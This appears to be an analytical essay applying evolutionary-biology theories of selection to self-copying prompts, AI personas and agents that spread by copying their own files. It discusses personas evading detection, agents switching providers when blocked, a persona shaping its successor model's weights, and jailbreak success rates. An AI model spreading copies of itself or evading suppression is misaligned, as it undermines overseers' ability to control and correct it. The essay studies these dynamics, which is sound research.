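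Douglas also expected personas to become better at evading detection within months if AI companies began to suppress them. He was less sure how they would respond to frequent model replacement, which might favour extreme generalists or make lineages die out often.

One commenter replied that these personas do not evolve by natural selection. Like the commenter who blamed training pressure, this one treats the personas as by-products of training, but also argues that computers copy the weights without errors, so the copies have no variation for selection to act on unless someone deliberately engineers it.

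The commenter makes a good argument about weights, but seeds and spores are texts, and people and models alter texts as they pass them on. The simulated market shows that prompts can evolve while the weights stay fixed, although Pilgrim and colleagues had to engineer the process. In the 20-hop chains, the agents themselves altered the texts. The commenter could still be right about what happened in 2025, since showing that selection is possible does not show that it caused the wave.

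By October 2026, the prediction that distinct strains would appear had become hard to test. Douglas had warned that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, because there would be few rounds of copying. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model that had started most of the known cases, so a lack of distinct strains could mean either weak selection or too few hosts.

Resemblance between spiral texts is also poor evidence of common descent. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that their texts shared themes with the personas that Lopez described, so they compared selected texts with ones that a language model had written from scratch. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99 per cent of the selected texts and 96 per cent of the unselected ones, and language about resonance appeared in 22 and 29 per cent respectively. Most of the other models they tried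 produced similar themes. Two spiral texts may therefore look related because models tend to write this way when asked for a text that spreads.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence about texts that agents could spread without human help. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts made up to 18 March 2026 and found roughly 2,000, from about 400 accounts, that tried to spread a self-copying message. Most of the clusters that looked like outbreaks came from a few accounts posting repeatedly. In the most prominent cluster, seven accounts posted at nearly the same rate. Some other agents reposted as requested, but activity died out soon after the seven stopped.

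Only one cluster, which promoted a religion for AI agents, had more independent activity and continued slightly longer than its main poster did, though people may have spread some of it. The search started from keywords for explicit requests to spread a message, so it could have missed subtler texts. It found some first copies but no chain of agents passing a text from one to another, which strains need in order to evolve.

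## Whether fitness can be assigned to the prompt alone

One text that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested succeeded in about 60 per cent of hops on Gemini 3 Flash but only about 5 per cent on GPT-5.4. For a network with equal numbers of both models, we could assign the text an average success rate of 32.5 per cent. Biologists average the fitness of genes in much the same way, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about whether that average describes the gene itself or only summarizes how it fared in different bodies.

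### The case for the prompt

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection ultimately works on replicators. A body lasts one lifetime, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but a gene can survive as copies for thousands of generations. Dawkins compared genes to rowers whose coach wants to find the best crew. The coach can shuffle the rowers among several boats and race them many times. A good rower sometimes loses because of weak crewmates, but over many races, boats with good rowers win more often. The coach can therefore choose rowers by their average results, even though each result depends on the whole crew.

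The argument applies well to prompts because a host's model and tools normally stay in place while the text is copied to new hosts. The text is therefore the only part of a successful combination that runs in many hosts, and its fitness can be averaged over them. V_prompt is the variance among prompts in this average, and it is the only part of the variance in fitness that carries over when copies land on hosts at random.

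In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended a more careful version of the case for assigning fitness to genes. They treat a gene's fitness as relative to its environment, which includes the organism's other genes. On their view, a gene that helps beside one partner gene and does harm beside another is like a gene for thick fur, which helps in a cold climate and does harm in a hot one. This approach is easier to justify for prompts, because the host model is already considered separate from the text.

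### An average that names no cause

Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin had already objected to this kind of averaging in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). Their main example was a gene whose carriers are fittest with one copy rather than two or none, as with the sickle-cell gene where malaria is common.

People carry two copies of the gene for one part of haemoglobin, the protein that transports oxygen in the blood. Someone with two copies of the sickle-cell variant, S, develops a serious disease. Someone with one S and one ordinary copy, A, is a *heterozygote* and has some protection against malaria. Where malaria is common, heterozygotes survive better than people with two ordinary copies. With invented survival rates, the two variants look like this:

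| | Partner gene is A | Partner gene is S | Average if 80% of partners are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Variant S | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

If four fifths of the genes in the population are A and people mate at random, both variants have an average survival rate of 0.84 and neither becomes more common. Someone who counted only genes would miss that 16 per cent of each generation dies before reproducing, and that heterozygotes make up 32 per cent of newborns but 38 per cent of adults.

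Sober and Lewontin concluded that the averages are arithmetically correct but don't identify a cause. Selection acts on people with particular pairs of genes, and the average for S combines a large benefit in one pairing with a large harm in the other. They relied on a general rule that a factor causes an outcome in a population only if it makes the outcome more likely in some contexts and less likely in none. S fails this test because it improves survival when paired with A and reduces it when paired with another S.

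Prompts J and K fail it in the same way. J leaves five copies in host type X and one in Y, while K leaves one in X and five in Y. Replacing K with J therefore adds four copies in X and removes four in Y. In an even mix of hosts, both prompts average three copies, which masks the strong selection within each host type, just as the tie at 0.84 masks the deaths.

The objection holds even when the two prompts' averages are not tied. If X makes up three quarters of the hosts, J averages four copies and K two, but J still does worse than K in Y, so under Sober and Lewontin's rule J's wording is not a cause of success across the whole network. A prompt whose lead varies in size between host types but never becomes a deficit does satisfy the rule. The objection therefore applies only where the prompts' ranking changes between host types, and it does not depend on the choice of scale.

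### Replies to the objection

Sterelny and Kitcher replied that ordinary explanations in biology would fail the same test. Dark moths survived better than pale ones in woods blackened by soot because birds had more trouble seeing them. But a sooty wood may still contain a few pale trunks, where a dark moth is worse off. Biologists average over the trunks and still conclude that dark wings affected survival. An objection to all averaging over contexts would therefore apply to whole organisms too.

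The jailbreak measurements by Chang and colleagues suggest that the rule would be severe for prompts. When one template led another by more than 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a separately pretrained model in about 9 per cent of comparisons. If reversals on different models were independent, a lead of that size would have about a 61 per cent chance of reversing on at least one of ten further models. Under the rule, most texts that people would reasonably call effective would then have no overall effect. The rule seems too strict as a general test of causation, but it is a useful warning about J and K, where the reversal affects a large share of the hosts.

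Another reply is to stop averaging. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, point out that Sober and Lewontin define a gene's fitness as its average over the bodies it occurs in, while other biologists and philosophers give the gene a separate fitness in each kind of body. The table for A and S gives these separate fitnesses, and it shows that S does better than A beside an A and much worse than A beside an S. The charge of confusing an outcome with a cause applies to the average of 0.84, not to the four figures it is calculated from.

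Nothing in J's wording shows that X and Y are the hosts to distinguish, so researchers have to study hosts before they can draw up such a table. A critic could raise this as an objection, and it is a good point about how people learn what a prompt does, but it does not make the table's entries false. It does mean that "J is fit" is incomplete until somebody specifies a host type or a mix of hosts.

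### Hosts are not made of prompts

The comparison between genes and prompts fails because their contexts come from different sources. A gene's partner comes from the same pool as the gene itself, so a variant that becomes common changes its own environment. If A rises from 80 to 90 per cent of the genes, most copies of A have another A as a partner. A's average fitness is then 0.82 and S's is 0.92, so A becomes rarer. Its frequency returns to 80 per cent after any small disturbance.

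J's spread has no such effect on its hosts, because operators decide how many X and Y hosts there are. In an even mix of hosts, if chance takes J from 50 to 60 per cent of the prompts, nothing pulls it back. If three quarters of the hosts are X, J keeps rising towards 100 per cent, unless each host type can send only a limited number of notes. Without such a limit, the two prompts have no stable mixture like the one in the sickle-cell case, which the averages explain quite well once we let them vary with the frequency of the genes.

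The other difference is that in most networks a prompted host doesn't have offspring as a person does. Sober and Lewontin could assign fitness to the person with a particular pair of genes, because people have children. A prompted host sends out a text, which another host with its own model and tools takes in. An argument against assigning fitness to the prompt alone is therefore not enough to justify assigning it to the prompt and host together, unless something about the host is passed on with the text.

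The parallel partly returns when hosts keep several notes in memory. Suppose each agent holds two self-copying notes, and a note's success depends on which other note is there. Other prompts are then part of the host, so a common prompt changes the conditions it meets. The table for A and S could describe such a network with little change. In the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, later agents usually held ordinary instructions as well as the text, and they failed to pass it on much more often than the first agents did. This makes it plausible that neighbouring texts affect a prompt's success, but the ordinary instructions were not competing to be copied.

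### The copied text and the entity that acts

Dawkins's replicators both produce copies and influence the world around them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher David Hull split this idea in two. He kept the word "replicator" for what is copied and used "interactor" for what interacts as a whole with its environment. If swift deer escape from wolves, the interactor is the deer, and the replicators are the genes that make it swift.

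The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an interactor can be a gene, a chromosome, an organism or a group, and that biologists usually measure its success by counting replicators. They can count genes for swiftness, for example, although the organism does the running. Similarly, counting copies of a prompt does not show that the prompt produced them by itself, which removes one common argument for assigning fitness to it alone.

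For J in an X host, the natural interactor is the prompted host, because it writes the file, chooses recipients and may attract the attention of an operator who deletes everything. The text does none of these things while it is unread. It is still the replicator, since it is what the next host receives.

Some steps of copying do not depend on the host model. If a shared memory rejects all notes longer than 500 words, a longer note fails because of its length, whichever model submits it. At that step the text itself interacts as a whole with its environment, so it is both the replicator and the interactor. At the step where a model either acts on the note or ignores it, the interactor is again the prompted host.

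Copying can also involve two prompted hosts, because a recipient has to take the text in after a sender passes it on. In the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, recipients caused about half of the failures when the sender kept the text in the file that fed its system prompt. Counting only the sending host as the interactor would leave those failures out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Brandon proposed calling the question about replicators the *units* of selection debate and the question about interactors the *levels* of selection debate. Under that division, "the prompt" can be the answer to the first question and "the prompted host" the answer to most of the second without contradiction.

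### A test based on variance

Hull's distinction separates the roles, but it does not establish how much variation a role must carry before selection can act on it. *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates* (1986) discusses a stricter definition by the philosopher William Wimsatt. He argued that Lewontin's three conditions (variation, differences in reproduction and heritable fitness) are met by entities that are either units of selection or made up of them. A herd, for example, could meet the conditions only because its fast deer do. Wimsatt therefore required heritable differences in fitness that do not depend on context and do not already appear at a lower level.

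For prompts, this comes close to counting V_prompt and leaving out V_pair. Applied to J and K with random landing, the definition gives these results:

| Share of hosts that are X | Context-independent variance between prompts (V_prompt) | Is the prompt a unit? | Is the prompted host a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | no | no |
| Three quarters | 1 | yes | no |
| All | 4 | yes | no |

In the first row, runs differ fivefold in the number of copies they leave, yet nothing in the network qualifies as a unit. This is correct as a forecast, because neither text becomes more common and no successful pairing lasts beyond the round. If copies tend to stay in their parent's host type, the pairing effect is partly heritable and the last column changes.

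The definition has two weaknesses that come from analysis of variance. Its result depends on the mix of hosts, as the rows show, and it can also depend on the scale used to measure fitness when prompts keep the same rank across hosts. The test is still useful, but the claim that "the unit of selection is the prompt" applies only to one population on one scale, as a heritability estimate does.

### Two of Godfrey-Smith's scales

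A yes-or-no definition also does not distinguish a V_prompt of 0.01 from one of 4. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) prefers to treat such questions as matters of degree. He places populations on several scales, and the clearest examples of evolution by natural selection score high on most of them.

Two of the scales are useful here. *Fidelity of inheritance* is how closely offspring resemble their parents. The other is how much differences in reproduction depend on *intrinsic* features, which an individual would keep if it moved elsewhere. A deer's leg muscles are intrinsic, but its distance from a tree that lightning is about to strike is not. If lightning causes most of the differences in reproduction, the population may change, but deer will not become better at anything as a result.

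Prompts can fall almost anywhere on these two scales:

| Type of population | Fidelity | Dependence on the text's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, mostly prompt variance | high | high |
| Exact copies, mostly pairing variance | high | low across the whole mix, high within a host type |
| Exact copies, mostly host or chance variance | high | low everywhere |
| Freely reworded copies, mostly prompt variance | low | high |

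The jailbreak measurements suggest that if copying behaved like non-refusal, prompts run on models post-trained from the same pretraining run would fall near the top row, because pairing variance was tiny across those models. Fine differences between prompts on models from separate pretraining runs would fall nearer the second row, because pairing variance made up more than half of the variance in those differences.

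A prompt's wording has a large effect in every host, but which wording does better depends on the host. Pairing variance therefore differs from chance events such as lightning strikes. No change in a deer's muscles would save it from lightning, whereas replacing J with K in Y produces four more copies.

The score on the second scale also depends on where we draw the boundary of the individual. Take J and K in an even mix. If the individual is the text, inheritance is perfect, but none of the difference in copying success is intrinsic to it, because both texts average three copies. If the individual is the text together with its host, all of the difference is intrinsic, because the pair includes everything that affects copying. But inheritance is then imperfect, because the slope of copies on parents equals host persistence, f, which is zero when copies land at random. Redrawing the boundary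 raises the score on the second scale but lowers the score for inheritance, and the network is no better suited to sustained selection. I expect any proposal to solve the problem by definition alone to face the same trade-off.

### Texts that depend on outside machinery

Godfrey-Smith uses the term *scaffolded* for reproducers that rely on outside machinery to copy them. Viruses are the clearest case. When a retrovirus such as HIV infects a cell, the viral sequence ends up in the cell's own DNA. The cell then transcribes it back into RNA and makes the proteins for the new virus's coat. Godfrey-Smith notes that, apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. He calls this *formal reproduction*, in which the parent supplies a form and the cell supplies the matter.

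Copying a note is formal reproduction too. The philosopher James Griesemer would exclude both cases, because he requires that parents build offspring partly out of their own material. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because retroviruses plainly evolve without meeting it. He requires only that we know which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and the next begins. A log of file contents usually provides this information.

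He is more doubtful about *prions*, misfolded proteins that make other proteins of the same kind misfold. The second protein already existed and only changed shape, so this may be transformation rather than reproduction. The same doubt applies to spiral personas. A host that saves a seed in a new file has made something new, but a seed that brings out a character already latent in the model's weights has mostly changed something that already existed.

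A prompt that relies on its host for copying, known as a scaffolded reproducer, can still have a fitness of its own. If every host copied texts by the same rules, prompts would depend completely on their hosts but differ in success only because of their wording. Heritability depends on whether different hosts favour different texts. A scaffolded reproducer is more exposed to such differences because it carries so little of its own copying machinery.

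Prompts and viruses also differ in who supplies the machinery that copies them. Godfrey-Smith observes that formal reproducers depend on other entities that reproduce in a different way, as viruses depend on cells. Cells divide, whereas companies train models and operators start new hosts, so a prompt can lose its machinery through a business decision unrelated to the prompt's success.

### Two ways of keeping the accounts

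Kerr and Godfrey-Smith doubt that biologists have to choose one bearer of fitness. They compare two ways of describing a population whose members live in groups. The *contextual* description assigns fitness only to individuals and treats the group as part of each individual's environment. The *collective* description assigns each group a total output and records how its members share it.

Suppose a group has n members, i of type A and the rest of type B. Each A leaves αᵢ copies and each B leaves βᵢ. The group's total output, πᵢ, and the share of it that goes to A, φᵢ, are

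πᵢ = iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ

φᵢ = iαᵢ / πᵢ

For a mixed group, the translation can also be reversed, since αᵢ = φᵢπᵢ / i and βᵢ = (1 − φᵢ)πᵢ / (n − i). The two descriptions therefore contain the same information.

One of their examples is a race on tandem bicycles. A win pays each rider $10, and special shoes cost the rider who buys them $1. A pair with no special shoes cannot win, a pair with one set wins half the time, and a pair with two sets always wins. The expected earnings are:

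| | Partner without shoes | Partner with shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Rider with shoes | $4 | $9 |
| Rider without shoes | $0 | $5 |

In a mixed pair, the rider who bought shoes earns $4 and the one who did not earns $5. If earnings are fitness and riders pair up at random, buyers still take over. On a collective account, this happens because pairs with no, one and two buyers earn totals of $0, $9 and $18, and these differences between pairs outweigh the buyers' disadvantage within mixed pairs. On a contextual account, it happens because shoes add $4 to a rider's earnings whatever the partner does. Starting from equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, both accounts predict that buyers will make up 72 per cent of the next generation.

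The same translation works for prompts if we treat all the notes in one host type as a group. For example, X hosts might hold three J notes and three K notes, and Y hosts one of each. If we count by prompt, J leaves 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16 copies and K leaves 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. If we count by host type, the X hosts produce 18 copies, five sixths of them J, and the Y hosts produce 6, one sixth of them J. Both counts give 16 copies of J out of 24.

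Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the two descriptions because each makes different facts easy to see. Counting by prompt shows that J is gaining, while counting by host type shows that all of its gain comes from X, which would help an operator decide where to intervene.

Sober and Lewontin's objection was about causes, so mathematical equivalence does not answer it. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued similarly about groups, saying that an account in terms of individuals can predict the evolution of altruism but cannot explain it. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith deliberately leave open whether group selection is a causal force.

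This question matters less for prompts than for genes or groups, because a researcher can test every text in every host. Once the results are complete, both sides agree about the effect of every change of text and every change of host. They can still disagree about whether the average over hosts should be called a cause, but no further experiment would settle that, and the disagreement seems largely to be about the word "cause".

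### Bourrat on levels and time

Pierrick Bourrat goes further than pluralism in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* (2015). He argues that if we measure individuals and groups in the same environment and over the same period, selection between groups is a by-product of selection between individuals. The levels appear to differ when people measure the fitness of one over a longer period than that of the other.

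Over one round, J in an X host leaves five copies, whether we credit them to the text or to the prompted host. These are the same five copies, so they don't need a second process to explain them. Over two rounds, the number is 25 if the first copies all stayed in X hosts and 15 if they scattered over an even mix. Comparing one round's copies for the text with two rounds' copies for the prompted host would therefore show a difference between levels that comes only from counting over different numbers of rounds.

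This fits his view of heritability as a causal but local quantity. The one-round figure for J in X applies only to that host type. Extending it to two rounds requires further facts about the network, and counting the host as part of the individual does not provide them.

Statistical methods do not supply them either. *Contextual analysis*, which John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler developed, relates an individual's fitness both to its own traits and to those of its group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* criticises Bourrat's 2022 work for seeming to demand that such a tool also divide up the population. On this view, scientists have to do that themselves by applying the tool intelligently to a particular case. Similarly, a researcher who regressed copying success on features of texts and hosts could estimate how much the pairing of J with X matters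 only after somebody had decided to record which hosts were X.

### What the choice changes in a forecast

If two forecasters both have the full table of prompts and host types, the current mix of hosts and the rule for which hosts receive copies, they can make the same forecast even if one assigns fitness to the prompt and the other to the prompt-host pair. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith make the corresponding point about groups, that forecasting beyond one generation requires knowing how groups form, whichever description the forecaster uses.

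Replacing the table with one number per prompt can make a forecast badly wrong when contact between agents isn't random. The text that succeeded 60 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5 per cent on GPT-5.4 has an average success rate of 32.5 per cent if half of the agents run each model. If each carrier meets three other agents at random and the measured rates hold over many hops, each carrier produces an average of 0.975 new ones, so the text should slowly die out. But if agents meet only others running the same model, each Gemini carrier produces 1.8 new ones. After ten rounds, one Gemini carrier has led to more than 350, while the text has vanished among the GPT-5.4 agents.

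A single fitness value per prompt also goes out of date when the mix of hosts changes, whereas someone with the table of fitness by prompt and host can quickly recalculate it for the new mix.

Even an average that covers every host and every year can mislead if it combines separate histories. Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, describes populations that usually grow by 10 per cent a year but in about one year in ten shrink to 30 per cent of their size. Their expected size rises by 2 per cent a year because a few populations become enormous, yet almost all of them eventually die out. A prompt in many separate networks, each of which occasionally switches all its hosts to a hostile model, could follow the same pattern. Its average growth would be positive, but it would still probably disappear from any particular network.

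## When the host is passed on with the prompt

Prompt J leaves five copies of its text in a host of type X, but it does not copy the host. The prompt and host can count as one unit only if something about the host also reaches the next generation.

### A test for pairs

Pairs of prompt and host clearly vary and leave different numbers of copies, so only the last of Lewontin's three conditions, inheritance, is in doubt. To meet it, a pair must produce similar pairs that can reproduce in turn.

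A researcher can test this by keeping the text the same and changing the parent's host, for example by comparing copies of J made in X hosts with copies made in Y hosts. Because the texts are identical, any lasting difference in success must come through the hosts. In the rank reversal table, where J does better in X and K does better in Y, the two groups of J copies do equally well if copies land in hosts at random. If host persistence is 0.5, each copy from an X host leaves two more copies than one from a Y host.

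X hosts might make more copies of every text, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison with K. If K's copies from X hosts also did better by two, the copies would be inheriting productive hosts rather than a good match. In the table they do worse by two, so the match between text and host recurs.

Moving the text to another network helps to show why the match recurs. Suppose half the hosts in the home network are X, while in the new network only a tenth are, and agents there contact one another at random. The table shows how many copies made by J in an X host would run in an X host again:

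| Why copies end up in X hosts | Home network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 50% | 10% |
| Agents often contact their own type (f = 0.5) | 75% | 10% |
| The text names X, and the software obeys 80% of the time | 90% | 82% |
| The text turns its new host into an X, and this works 80% of the time | 90% | 82% |

When agents mostly contact their own type, the network keeps a prompt with the same type of host, but this match is lost when the prompt leaves the network. A prompt that names or converts its host carries the cause of the match with it. Naming a host model works only while somebody still runs it, so it fails once the developer withdraws the model. Converting a host works on any model that the prompt can change.

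### Partners gathered afresh each generation

Biologists disagree about whether selection acts on a similar pair as a unit. The pair is the *holobiont*, an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. *Simulating transgenerational hologenomes under selection with RITHMS* (2025), citing Theis and colleagues, calls the holobiont the ultimate unit of selection. *A community perspective on the concept of marine holobionts* (2019) notes criticism by Douglas and Werren and by Moran and Sloan, and concludes that biologists should consider the idea but not accept it as the default explanation.

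Much of the dispute concerns how the microbes reach the next generation. Young mammals get some microbes from their mothers during birth and nursing, which biologists call *vertical* transmission. They pick up others from their surroundings (*horizontal* transmission), and the community keeps changing throughout life. If offspring got all their microbes from their surroundings, the animal and each kind of microbe would still have their own lineages, but a successful combination of them would end when the animal died.

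*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares two models by Roughgarden. In both, animals with more microbes have more offspring, but only in the vertical model do parents pass their microbes on. According to the paper, Zhang and Li claim that reproduction with horizontal transmission is not evolution by natural selection, but the paper argues that holobionts may still adapt through what it calls cumulative selection. J likewise doesn't reliably pass on its host when its copies land at random in an even mix of hosts. An X host running J makes five copies, but on average only half of them land on X hosts.

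However, offspring that gather new partners don't have to gather them at random. *Simulating transgenerational hologenomes under selection with RITHMS* notes that an animal's genes influence which microbes colonise it. If offspring inherit genes that attract the same microbes, the same combination of genes and microbes can recur even though no microbe passes from parent to child. A prompt that names its host model would work in a similar way.

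*The Informational Model of the Holobiont* (2026) points out that selection on a host together with its microbes may be relevant even when the combination is passed on incompletely. The paper develops statistical tests of whether selection's effects come from changes in the hosts, in the microbes or in specific associations between them. These three sources correspond roughly to the host, prompt and pairing terms, so the tests might also work on a log of prompts and hosts. The paper illustrates the tests only with simulated octopuses.

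The analogy is limited because microbes reproduce inside the animal, whereas a language model doesn't reproduce inside an agent. *Darwinian Selection Induces Lamarckian Adaptation in a Holobiont Model* (2016) includes selection on two timescales. Within an animal's lifetime, the fittest individual bacteria spread, while over generations of animals, selection favours communities that break down toxins better.

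### Texts that name their host

An ordinary configuration file can name the host model. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, the file that defines a *subagent*, a helper that handles part of a larger task, has a field for the model. The field can name a line of models, such as Sonnet or Haiku, or contain the word "inherit", in which case the software uses the same model as the main conversation. If the field is missing, the software uses a default.

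If somebody copies one of these files to another operator's computer, a file that names Haiku will request Haiku there too. A file with "inherit" will use whatever model the new operator has chosen, so it doesn't pass on its old host. Naming a model doesn't guarantee that it will be used, though. A later version of Anthropic's documentation mentions a way to force one model onto every subagent.

Naming a model in the body of a prompt has even less effect on which host runs it. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models rewrite their own prompts. In one set of 18 runs, a final prompt written by Grok-4 began by identifying its reader as Grok. Gemini 3 Pro replaced the AI label with a named persona in every run, such as "The Gardener". If the Grok prompt were pasted into Gemini, it would still name Grok, but the host would be Gemini.

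When a name in the text controls the host, the variance divides differently. Suppose the software always uses the named host, and four texts are equally common: J naming X, J naming Y, K naming X and K naming Y. They leave five, one, one and five copies, respectively. All the variance is now between texts, so V_prompt is 4, V_pair is zero and heritability is 1. Without the names, J and K had a heritability of zero in an even mix. If a text reliably determines its host, the pairing effect becomes a prompt effect, and we can again assign fitness to the text.

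A version of J that always gets an X host would multiply by five per round instead of three. If both versions started in equal numbers and there were enough X hosts, it would be about 165 times as common as plain J after ten rounds. But if X disappeared, plain J would still leave one copy per round in Y hosts, while a version that runs only on X would leave none.

### Agents that travel as text files

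*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes a possible threat from agents that could spread by copying the files that define them. About 50 KB of text distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of the framework is public, and the agent reaches its model over the internet, so it does not need to copy the model's weights. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much as the text.

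OpenClaw's documentation describes a workspace folder with files for operating instructions, persona and user preferences. The software loads the instructions and persona at the start of every session. It stores its configuration and the logins for model providers outside this folder, according to another page of the documentation. The configuration also sets the default model, according to ClawCentral's adaptation of the documentation, a less direct source. Copying the folder alone therefore doesn't determine which model the new agent will use.

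| Part of the running agent | Where a copy gets it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and persona | The copied files |
| History and to-do lists | The copied files, if the agent includes them |
| General tools | A fresh download of the public framework |
| Model | The configuration at the new site |
| Logins and money | The parent, a person or the new agent's own efforts |

This agent passes on much more of its host than a note in a shared folder does. It copies the system prompt and stored memory, which were part of the note's host, so any advantage that depends on a combination of instructions passes on whole. This could matter a great deal, given how strongly the system prompt affected jailbreaks in the work by Helm and colleagues. An advantage that depends on the model can still be lost with each move.

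The essay warns that these agents could switch to another provider if one blocked them. In March 2026, however, eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long periods. When few models are usable, a copied prompt is more likely to end up on its parent's model by chance. If models are equally common and one is chosen at random, it matches the parent's a third of the time with three models and a twentieth of the time with 20. As more models become capable enough, agents will have more models to run on but will be less likely to keep the pairing that made them successful.

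One commenter on the essay prefers to call these agents *scaffolded systems*, a term for a model together with its tools, prompts and memory. *The Artificial Self* lists this as one of several ways to draw the boundary of an AI, alongside the weights, the persona and a single conversation. In reply to the commenter, eggsyntax points out that the model does not have to be replicated, nor does most of the scaffolding. The test for pairs supports this reply, because the files have a lineage whichever models they run on, while the whole system has one only if its copies keep running on similar models.

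Even the set of files may not stay together. The essay predicts that agents will change their files by adding to them, and will split and combine them freely. If two agents exchanged half of their instructions, the exchange could break up a successful combination.

### A persona that helps to train its next host

In April 2026, researchers reported an experiment that passed on some of the model's behaviour as well. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples, until it favoured an "awakened" persona taken from Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve and turned the answers into specifications. Sonnet and the persona used these to produce 50 conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them.

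To measure the effect, the researchers offered each model seven descriptions of its identity, including the persona's, and had it rate them from −2 to +2. The figures below are the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. The models saw no persona prompt, so the figures reflect what was in their weights:

| Model | Preference for the persona |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | −1.08 |
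| GPT-4o after the researchers' own training (the parent) | +0.88 |
| Fresh GPT-4o after training on the 50 conversations | +1.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B before training | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B after training on the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

The 50 conversations raised the preference by 2.46 points in GPT-4o but only 0.17 in Llama. Each figure comes from four trials, so the change in Llama could easily be noise. The researchers suggest that Llama learned less because GPT-4o wrote the replies in the conversations, which would mean that the effect of this method for changing the host also depends on the host.

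A second test measured whether the parent could recognise its own answers. The parent, running with the persona prompt, wrote 50 questions and judged which of two answers to each was its own. A score near 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

| Source of the other answer | Parent chose its own |
|---|---|
| The parent again, with the prompt (control) | 52% |
| Trained copy of GPT-4o, with the prompt | 58% |
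| Trained copy of GPT-4o, without the prompt | 98% |
| Untrained GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |
| Trained Llama, with the prompt | 52% |

The 58 per cent for the trained GPT-4o is compatible with chance, but with only 50 questions the 95 per cent interval is wide, roughly 44 to 71 per cent. The same model was easy to spot without the prompt, so the new weights alone did not reproduce the persona's manner. With untrained GPT-4o, the parent chose the wrong answer 78 per cent of the time, so it could detect a difference but picked the other model's answers as more like its own. Training moved the result much closer to chance, which is some evidence that the new weights made the copy more faithful.

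There is no such evidence for Llama, because the reported comparisons do not include an untrained Llama with the persona prompt. The prompt alone might have produced the 52 per cent, so we can't separate its effect from the training's.

The result for Llama also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions asked which answer felt as if it came from an entity that shared the judge's identity, and the parent chose Llama's answer over its own 74 per cent of the time. The researchers thought it was favouring exaggerated versions of itself, so they added a warning about this. The figures in the table come from the revised test. A judge could score near 50 per cent because the answers are alike, or because some differences favour one answer and others favour the other.

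The experiment gives good evidence that a persona can help shape another model's weights, and weaker evidence that the resulting pair resembles its parent. It measured resemblance after one step, but did not measure how many copies the persona could make or test whether the new pair could train another. The persona also needed Sonnet's help, the researchers' work and access to models it could fine-tune. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* doubts that an agent relying on the most advanced models could do much useful fine-tuning.

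### When the text builds its own reader

*Self-Replicating Language Models* goes furthest in passing on the host, because each text contains the program for building the model that will read it. A fixed environment, called the box, runs this program to define and train a small model. The text is also the training data, so the model learns to write it out. The box then runs the model's output as the next program.

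In one of the paper's experiments, inherited copying errors affected fitness, unlike the errors in comments. A population of 100 began with a text that produced exact copies about 5.5 per cent of the time. After 16 generations, the rate was 92 per cent. All 88 working members of the last generation carried the same two mutations. One widened the network that read the text and the other made it learn faster, so the network copied the text more accurately.

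These pairs pass the test, since they produce similar pairs that reproduce in turn. But the differences between readers are differences between texts, as with a text that always gets the host it names. The box treats every text alike, so no pairing variance remains. The box is not inherited, and if somebody changed how randomly it samples a model's output, a different text might become the best copier.

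The paper also shows why offspring must be able to reproduce. In one population, the chance of becoming a parent depended only on how few resources it took to build a model. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Similarly, counting copied files would exaggerate an agent's fitness if most of them reached servers with no access to a model.

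Two other methods pass on the text and the model differently:

| Method | What happens to the text | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The text trains a new model | It passes on with occasional errors | The text rebuilds it |
| A program copies the weights with small random changes | The new weights write their own version | It passes on with those changes |
| A model teaches a new model using its own output | It passes on almost exactly | Its knowledge passes on in part |

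Copying the weights can make inheritance too exact for further evolution. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 stopped changing. The models in those 12 had begun to write a program that skipped the step for altering the weights, so every child was identical to its parent. Pairs that copy themselves perfectly have a complete joint lineage, but selection cannot act on them once they are all alike.

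Teaching preserved the text much better than it preserved the model's abilities. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models. A child trained on two billion tokens of its parent's output could usually write a working copy of the text, but on standard tests it scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent did. An advantage that depended on the parent's knowledge could therefore fade even if every copy of the text were exact.

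Training that child took about two days on a rented processor. The paper estimates that 100 better copies, each with about two thirds of the parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Copying 50 KB of agent files takes about a second, but the copy then runs on whatever model the new site uses.
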